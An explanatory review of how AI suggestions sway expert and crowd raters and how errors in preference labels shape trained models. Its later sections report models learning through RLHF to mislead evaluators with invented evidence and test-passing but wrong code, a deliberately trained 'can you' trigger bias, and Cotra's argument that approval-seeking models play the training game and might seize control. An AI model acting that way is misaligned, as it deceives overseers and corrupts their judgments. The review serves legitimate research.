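*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in 47 trained tutors and 48 Prolific workers. Participants judged whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise, which recognises specific effort rather than ability. Two senior tutors had labelled the replies, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements. After a short training module, each participant judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of help: a GPT-4 label alone, the label with highlighted text, the label with a written reason, and the label with both. The researchers fixed the labels' accuracy at 80%.

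The table averages results across the four kinds of help. The columns without AI show the error rates on the same kinds of reply when participants saw no label.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Workers, no AI | Workers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI was right (u) | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong (o) | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

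The tutors resisted more of the AI's wrong labels than the workers did, but also overrode more of its right ones. Four in five of the AI's labels were right, so the extra overriding lowered the tutors' accuracy more than the extra resistance raised it. The workers gained about four points from the AI and the tutors about two, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Neither group did as well as the AI alone.

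The tutors were no more accurate than the workers without AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who know more than the people they are compared with. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the workers.

At these error rates, the workers would be more accurate than the tutors whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But if the AI was right less than about 70% of the time, both groups would be less accurate than they would be without it. These estimates assume that people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily, which they might not do if they noticed its mistakes.

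Written reasons made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the reasons did not significantly improve accuracy. They also slowed participants down, from about 7 seconds per reply without AI to about 12 with both kinds of explanation.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether the source of a wrong suggestion matters. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the proposed grade too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the proposed grade too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from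 either a colleague or an algorithm, then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label left 22% more unfairness after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 14%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh grades. In an analysis of all the teachers together, however, the label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient grades.

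Teachers often left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. On average, they closed about half of the 3-point gap between the proposed grade of 5 and the correct grade when the proposal was harsh, and a little over a third when it was lenient. Some may have left part of the error on purpose, for instance by giving a weak student 4 instead of 2 as encouragement. No group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the proposal caused.

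The list marked every answer, so teachers needed no subject knowledge to work out the fair grade, and the experiment tests willingness to overrule a grade more than ability to find an error. Higher qualifications didn't protect against deference. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers who had postgraduate degrees, were under 51 or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. A Monash University press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, describes these teachers as the least likely to challenge the AI. The paper is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap.

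It is unclear why the teachers deferred to the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the deference to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

### Radiologists who give a good predictor too little weight

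*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of conditions from chest X-rays. Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard for comparison. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but they did not become more accurate on average. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

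To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Leaving aside a constant, their model is

log odds of the condition = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own evidence

Someone who combined two independent sources correctly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight.

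If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI's evidence, they should still have done better than with no AI. But they also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's evidence, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. If that evidence is new, the correct estimate is 63%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights reaches only 41%. If it only reflects a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the correct estimate is still 30%, and 41% is too high.

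The AI's predictions helped radiologists most when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They also cite a later analysis of their data in which neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI.

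### Why these results are compatible

The teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague, the tutors deferred less than laypeople did, and the radiologists deferred less than a perfect statistician would. The same person could do all three. To use invented numbers, an expert might move 20% of the way toward a colleague's score and 30% of the way toward an AI's, while a layperson moves 60% of the way toward the AI's and the best average weight is 50%.

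The choice of cases also determines which error a study can find. Every suggestion in the teacher experiment was wrong, so any movement toward a suggestion counted as over-reliance. If the imaginary expert faced a long series of mostly right suggestions, moving 30% of the way toward each one would be under-reliance. A developer who wants to know whether expert raters trust a model too much therefore has to test them on right and wrong suggestions in realistic proportions.

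A wider set of medical studies suggests that experts follow AI less than novices do, if there is any difference. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies that examined how expertise affected clinicians' actions. In four, experts followed the AI's recommendations less often than novices, and the other seven found no clear relationship. The review also found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two.

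### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Experts who follow an AI less often can still miss most of its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among the most experienced.

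These radiologists seem to have trusted the AI far more than those in the chest X-ray study did. They saw a single category instead of a probability, and they had just watched the system get ten cases right in a row. Either difference could have made them more likely to accept its suggestions.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.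 The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

The trial compared wrong advice with unaltered advice rather than with no advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect the missed benefit of unaltered advice rather than harm from wrong advice. An earlier trial suggests that physicians don't always gain much from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises that trial of 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

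Warnings about specific cases seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the traffic light gave them new information about which recommendations were doubtful, so the trial doesn't show that they became better at judging the advice themselves.

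Specialists can also be effective supervisors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught it, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. They often described the inventions as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which is easy to check against the patient's record. A plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to catch this way because it may not contradict anything in the record.

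### From a grade or diagnosis to a preference label

An AI's suggestion usually changes a preference label only when it tips the rater toward the other answer, whereas a teacher can move a grade part of the way toward a suggestion. In the earlier rater model, a suggestion would be one more cue. Suppose it adds one unit to the log odds of the answer it favors. When the suggestion is wrong, a rater who would have chosen the better answer 95% of the time still chooses it 87% of the time, but a rater who can't tell the answers apart drops from 50% to 27%. Wrong suggestions should therefore do the most damage on close pairs and subtle flaws, where experts are often unsure too.

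A wrong suggestion can also turn random errors into systematic ones. Raters who overlook a flaw when working unaided may split between the two answers, but if they all see the same wrong suggestion, they will tend to make the same error. The reward model then learns the AI's mistaken judgments as though they were human preferences.

A project can reduce this risk by asking raters for a judgment before it shows them the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar system for 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each made an independent assessment and the AI then synthesized the two. In a labelling project, recording the first judgment would also let the developer measure how often raters switched from a correct label to an incorrect one after seeing the model's judgment, and how often they did the reverse.

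### Preference labels made with and without help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how giving raters help affects their preference labels. They had the same people label three similar sets of answer pairs, one per condition, then trained a reward model on each set. In the first condition, the raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on each pair, including the qualities a user would want and a guideline for choosing. In the third, they could also use search engines and language models. They had to search the web when checking facts and have a model run any code, but they could not leave the decision entirely to a model.

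| Labels added to the starting data | Average reward-model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | |
| Answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With model-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| With notes, search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks, not the share of labels that were right. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the extra 0.7 points from the notes could be mostly chance. The gain from the full set of tools is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

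It isn't clear which tool produced that gain. A search result or a program's output gives a rater evidence to check, while a chatbot's verdict is mainly something to agree with. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. This suggests the raters did more than copy a model's opinion. The same people worked under all three conditions, so the experiment can't show whether experts or crowdworkers gain more from such tools.

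Wang and colleagues banned raters from using chatbots when labeling HelpSteer3-Preference. The ban keeps a model's preferences out of the labels, but raters may miss errors that a chatbot would have helped them find.

### Help that raters don't disclose

Both kinds of rule depend on what raters do unsupervised. A crowdworker paid by the task can earn more per hour by pasting the two answers into a chatbot and copying its choice. A developer could also end up paying a specialist's rate for a chatbot's judgment, since specialists may be just as tempted to do this when carefully checking a long answer can take half an hour.

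Raters' secret use of chatbots is hard to measure, whether they are experts or crowdworkers, because a preference label is a single click with no writing style to examine. Written justifications give researchers more to check, but a chatbot can write those too.

Agreement rates can rise when raters cheat by copying a chatbot. Suppose honest raters agree with one another, and with a popular chatbot, on 65% of pairs. If 30% of the pool copy the chatbot, the average agreement between two raters rises to 68%. If 60% copy it, agreement rises to 78%, and the raters appear to be more reliable.

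A developer could look for copying by including pairs on which popular chatbots choose the wrong answer. A rater who gets many of these wrong hasn't necessarily cheated, since people can make the same mistakes as a model on their own, as the clinicians who shared GPT-4's wrong answers may have done. A fairer test would give the same pairs to similarly qualified people working under supervision. If the remote raters chose the chatbots' wrong answers much more often than the supervised group, secret chatbot use would be a likely explanation.

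## Voting, screening and training on the labels

Raters who secretly copy the same chatbot also copy its mistakes, so hiring more of them adds votes but no new information. Hiring more honest raters doesn't correct the error either when a surface cue misleads most of them. A developer can take a majority vote or remove unreliable raters, but will still train the model on any errors that remain.

### What more votes buy

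In this invented example, four pairs of answers in five are ordinary, and one in five has a misleading cue, such as a confident tone in the wrong answer. Crowdworkers choose the better answer 65% of the time on ordinary pairs and 35% of the time on misleading ones. For domain experts, the figures are 85% and 50%. If an odd number of raters n judge a pair, and each is right with probability p, then

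P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crowdworker | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 3 crowdworkers | 72% | 28% | 63% |
| 9 crowdworkers | 83% | 17% | 70% |
| 25 crowdworkers | 94% | 6% | 76% |
| Unlimited crowdworkers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
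| 1 expert | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| 3 experts | 94% | 50% | 85% |
| Unlimited experts | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Using the vote of nine crowdworkers instead of one crowdworker's label raises overall accuracy from 59% to 70%. The whole gain comes from ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs, accuracy halves, because voting makes the more common choice win more often, even when it is wrong. Overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many crowdworkers vote.

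A single expert is more accurate than nine crowdworkers, and matching the expert would take about 35 of them. If these were real accuracies, the expert would be the cheaper way to reach 78% as long as an expert label cost less than about 35 crowdworker labels. Two more experts raise overall accuracy to 85%, and the gain again comes entirely from ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs the experts do no better than chance, so a vote of three is no more accurate than one expert. To get past 90%, the developer would have to make individual experts more accurate on misleading pairs, for instance by giving them more time or a search engine.

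The 90% limit also depends on experts being right exactly half the time on misleading pairs. If they were right 45% of the time, three experts would still score 84%, but the limit would drop to 80%, the same as for crowdworkers. At 55%, three experts would score 87% and the limit would be 100%. Most projects use only a few raters per pair, so the change in the limit would make little difference to their labels.

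If one expert and two crowdworkers vote with equal weight, their majority is right 72% of the time, less often than the expert alone. The best weight for an independent rater is the log odds that the rater is right. On ordinary pairs this is 1.73 for the expert and 0.62 for a crowdworker, so the expert should count for nearly three crowdworkers. On misleading pairs a crowdworker's weight should be negative, but the developer usually doesn't know which pairs those are.

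Disagreement among the crowdworkers wouldn't reveal the pairs they usually get wrong either. Crowdworkers are right 65% of the time on one kind of pair and wrong 65% of the time on the other, so a seven-to-two split is equally likely on both. Even when all nine agree, their choice is right only 80% of the time.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

The table assumes that, on a given kind of pair, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Raters who learned the same false rule or consult the same website break this assumption. A common approximation for the value of correlated votes is

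effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors.

*FindTheFlaws* shows that experts' errors can be correlated too. If their errors were independent, two clinicians would both have disagreed with the answer key on about 55 to 75 of the 319 questions, given how often each matched it. Both disagreed with it on 97, which implies a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.4, nine clinicians would give only about as much information as two independent ones. Some of the correlation comes from wrong keys and from questions that were hard for everyone, so it only roughly indicates how often experts share a false belief.

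A second or third expert improves the labels less when the experts' errors are correlated. Adding an expert who trained elsewhere might help more than adding another from the same hospital, unless the difference in training only reflects different local standards.

### Screening out inconsistent raters

A developer can also remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). These are scores for single requests rather than preference labels, but raters are easier to compare because they all judged every request.

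Some of the inconsistencies are clearly mistakes. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The two requests are equally dangerous and differ mainly in wording.

To measure inconsistency more generally, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater they calculated

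inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

They then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and across all raters, inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about half of the 13-point gap.

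The flipped verdicts come from a simulation in which five raters voted on whether each request scored above 50. Drawing all five from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them all from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% is close to these two counts combined (28 of 150 requests). If the figure does combine them, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of requests.

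Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters leaned toward permissiveness. This doesn't show that the stricter ratings were right, because a rater who condemns every request that mentions self-harm, including requests about preventing it, would be very consistent on that theme but wrong about the prevention requests.

The measure may even penalise raters for good judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at many levels of harm, so a careful rater should give requests within a theme different scores. They also took 84% of the requests from the middle five of 11 planned levels of harm, where a small shift in opinion can change the majority verdict. Removing the same raters would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

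Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen by questionnaire. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items instead, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items can catch people who click at random, but not people who make the same mistake each time. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

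If a fifth of the crowdworkers in the voting example click at random and repeated items identify them all, removing them raises the accuracy of a single label from 59% to 61%. Accuracy rises from 65% to 69% on ordinary pairs but falls from 35% to 31% on misleading pairs, where the random clickers were right half the time, more often than the remaining raters. Voting with an unlimited crowd is still limited to 80% accuracy.

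A test with known answers can remove misled raters as well, but only if it includes enough misleading pairs. A ten-pair test drawn at random from the example would include two on average, which is too few to tell a careful rater from a lucky one. The developer also has to know the right answers to these pairs, which may require an expert.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training can make the remaining errors more common, because a language model can learn to produce the kinds of answers that raters misjudge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a competition problem. In both tasks the researchers knew which answers were correct.

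For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers call both groups experts, but those in the reading task were closer to trained contractors. The researchers had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, accepted the model's arguments blindly or appeared to use ChatGPT.

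They trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
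|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence. One model made up statistics that persuaded an evaluator. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

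Less effort doesn't explain the change. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, evaluators used all three minutes before and after training. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could check quotations and skim for relevant paragraphs but not read everything.

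In the two versions of the reading task, evaluators rejected 59% and 53% of the wrong answers before the model's training, and 35% and 30% after it. The later rates are below the 50% expected from coin flips. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing, a majority vote would have rejected more of them than a single evaluator did before training, and fewer after it. Some wrong answers were probably easy to reject and others fooled nearly everyone, so the effect of voting would have varied.

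Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of human judgments or simple tests. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less than those of the other trained models. This suggests that most of the damage came from errors in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Better labels should therefore help, but the study didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show how much of that improvement experts would provide. It also used small models from 2023, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

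### Correct labels that teach a bias

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature even when every rater chooses correctly. If good answers tend to share an irrelevant feature, the labels don't record whether raters liked the quality or the feature. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built an extreme version of this problem. They trained a model to give two kinds of answers whenever a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

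An AI judge, GPT-4.1, ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. However, when two answers were otherwise similar, the judge chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

To check that people would choose similarly, the researchers asked 20 Prolific workers to pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts each. They excluded seven prompts on which a worker had picked the same answer as both best and worst, leaving 993. Only the best answer mentioned AI on 358 of these (36.05%), and only the worst did on 13 (1.31%). The answers that mentioned AI were better, so the workers were not necessarily making a mistake. Replacing them with experts would probably have made the pattern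 stronger.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned AI in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of the language model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 100%. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and claims that women are superior to men.

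In the rater model, the GPT-4.1 judge had no positive weight b_k on the word "AI", but the reward model acquired one because the word was correlated with quality. A developer could separate the two by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in whether they contain the word. This works only for features the developer already suspects. Asking raters to explain their choices might reveal which feature they were rewarding, although they might not think to mention an irrelevant word that appeared in both good and bad answers.

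Even a reward model without the bias didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which preferred the answer without "AI" when two answers had similar content. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still increased the share that mentioned AI, because the model's good answers nearly always mentioned it. In another experiment, repeated rounds of labelling and training eventually suppressed the word, but the answers then improved more slowly.

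The researchers designed the model to have this flaw, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. Training on the skewed labels had a much weaker effect on two models without the flaw, raising the share of answers that mentioned AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. When the researchers mixed skewed pairs into Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the bias grew if 5% of the pairs were skewed, but apparently not at 3%. These results are for one easily recognised word, so they don't establish a safe error rate for other biases.

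### Aiming for approval or for the right answer

Label errors may also influence which goal a model learns. Two models with the same knowledge could have different goals, one to give the correct answer and the other to give the answer the rater will approve of. Both give the same answer and earn the same reward where raters judge correctly, but the second earns more where raters make predictable mistakes, because it gives the answer they will wrongly prefer. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it should favour the model whose goal is approval.

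Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She calls such behaviour "playing the training game". She assumes a model that can do scientific research and understand its own training, including its raters' psychology, and a developer that races ahead with only basic safety measures. She argues that such a model would probably try to seize control after deployment, but the argument about label errors doesn't depend on that prediction.

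In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by saying so. Hiring the leading astronomers of the time as raters might not have helped, since nearly all of them also believed that the Sun orbits the Earth. Cotra lists several measures that would improve a model's everyday behaviour without removing the incentive to aim for approval, including hiring better-informed people who think for longer.

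A simple calculation shows what better raters would change. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the label favours it and 0 if it doesn't. Let f be the share of items with predictable errors, and w the chance that the label on such an item favours the wrong answer. The approval-seeking model earns w on these items and the other model earns 1 − w, so

extra reward per item = f × (2w − 1)

As an invented example, suppose labels favour the wrong answer 70% of the time on 5% of items. The approval-seeking model then gains 0.02 per item. If experts reduce this to 60% of the time on 2% of items, the gain falls by a factor of five, to 0.004, but is still positive.

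The gain disappears on any item where w falls to 50% or below. A model trained to maximize approval then has no incentive to give the wrong answer, even if experts still make many mistakes on that item. To remove the incentive, experts only have to be right at least half the time on every kind of item whose errors the model can predict, but this is hard to guarantee when a whole profession shares a belief.

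Voting can make labels more accurate overall while increasing the incentive to give wrong answers. In the earlier example, a fifth of the pairs were misleading, and a single crowdworker favoured the wrong answer on 65% of them. The approval-seeking model would gain 0.06 per pair by giving the wrong answer on the misleading ones. With nine voters, the label favours the wrong answer on 83% of misleading pairs, and the gain rises to 0.13, because voting removes random errors that had reduced it.

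### Would training pick up such a small difference?

A gain of 0.004 may be too small to affect what a model learns. The two models' rewards would differ on only 2% of items, so the gain would take about 5,000 items to reach two standard errors. The gain of 0.02 would take about 500. A small but steady advantage could still add up over a long training run, because training doesn't require a difference to be statistically significant.

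Aiming for approval could also have a disadvantage, because the model has to predict what raters will like. Suppose it misjudges them on 1% of the other items, and labels on those items favour the correct answer 85% of the time. It then loses about 0.007 per item, which leaves a net gain of 0.013 in the first case but a loss of 0.003 in the second. If predicting raters is harder than knowing the right answer, better labels could therefore make aiming for approval the worse strategy even if some predictable errors remain. But a model as capable as the one Cotra imagines might hardly ever misjudge raters.

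If nearly all labels reward correct answers, a model may also learn to be correct in general and never learn the rare errors. The result with 3% of skewed pairs gives this some support, but Hahm and colleagues tested whether a reward model learned to favour a word, not what goal a language model learned. The reward also comes from the reward model rather than directly from raters, so the language model gains nothing by exploiting an error that the reward model didn't learn. Errors are easier to learn if they share an obvious feature, such as agreement with the user, than if they are scattered across unrelated subjects.

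Another objection is that a model needn't aim for reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the view that reward "chisels" habits into a model, each tied to a certain kind of situation. A model might learn to flatter users and write confidently without generally aiming to please raters. The essay itself counts a model as seeking reward if it behaves as if it chooses actions it believes will lead to reward, and makes no claim about how the model works inside.

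*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls a collection of such habits a kludge and gives sycophantic remarks to users as an example. A kludge can earn as much reward in training as a model that aims for reward directly. The results of Wen and colleagues fit either explanation. Their small models could have learned to write persuasive arguments and code that passes simple tests without representing the evaluators.

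Redwood Research still takes both possibilities seriously in its more recent writing. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends reward-seeking to a wider family of motivations that aim at reward or something close to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to this family. The essay calls its analysis speculative.

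Researchers could test whether a model has a fixed habit of sounding confident or aims for approval by changing what it believes about its raters. They could give it questions on which crowdworkers and specialists make different mistakes and tell it, at random, which group will judge the answer. If the model only has the habit, it should make the same factual errors in both cases. If it aims for approval, it should give more wrong answers when it expects the raters to miss the errors. The researchers would have to compare only the factual claims, since a model might reasonably use simpler language for a layperson.
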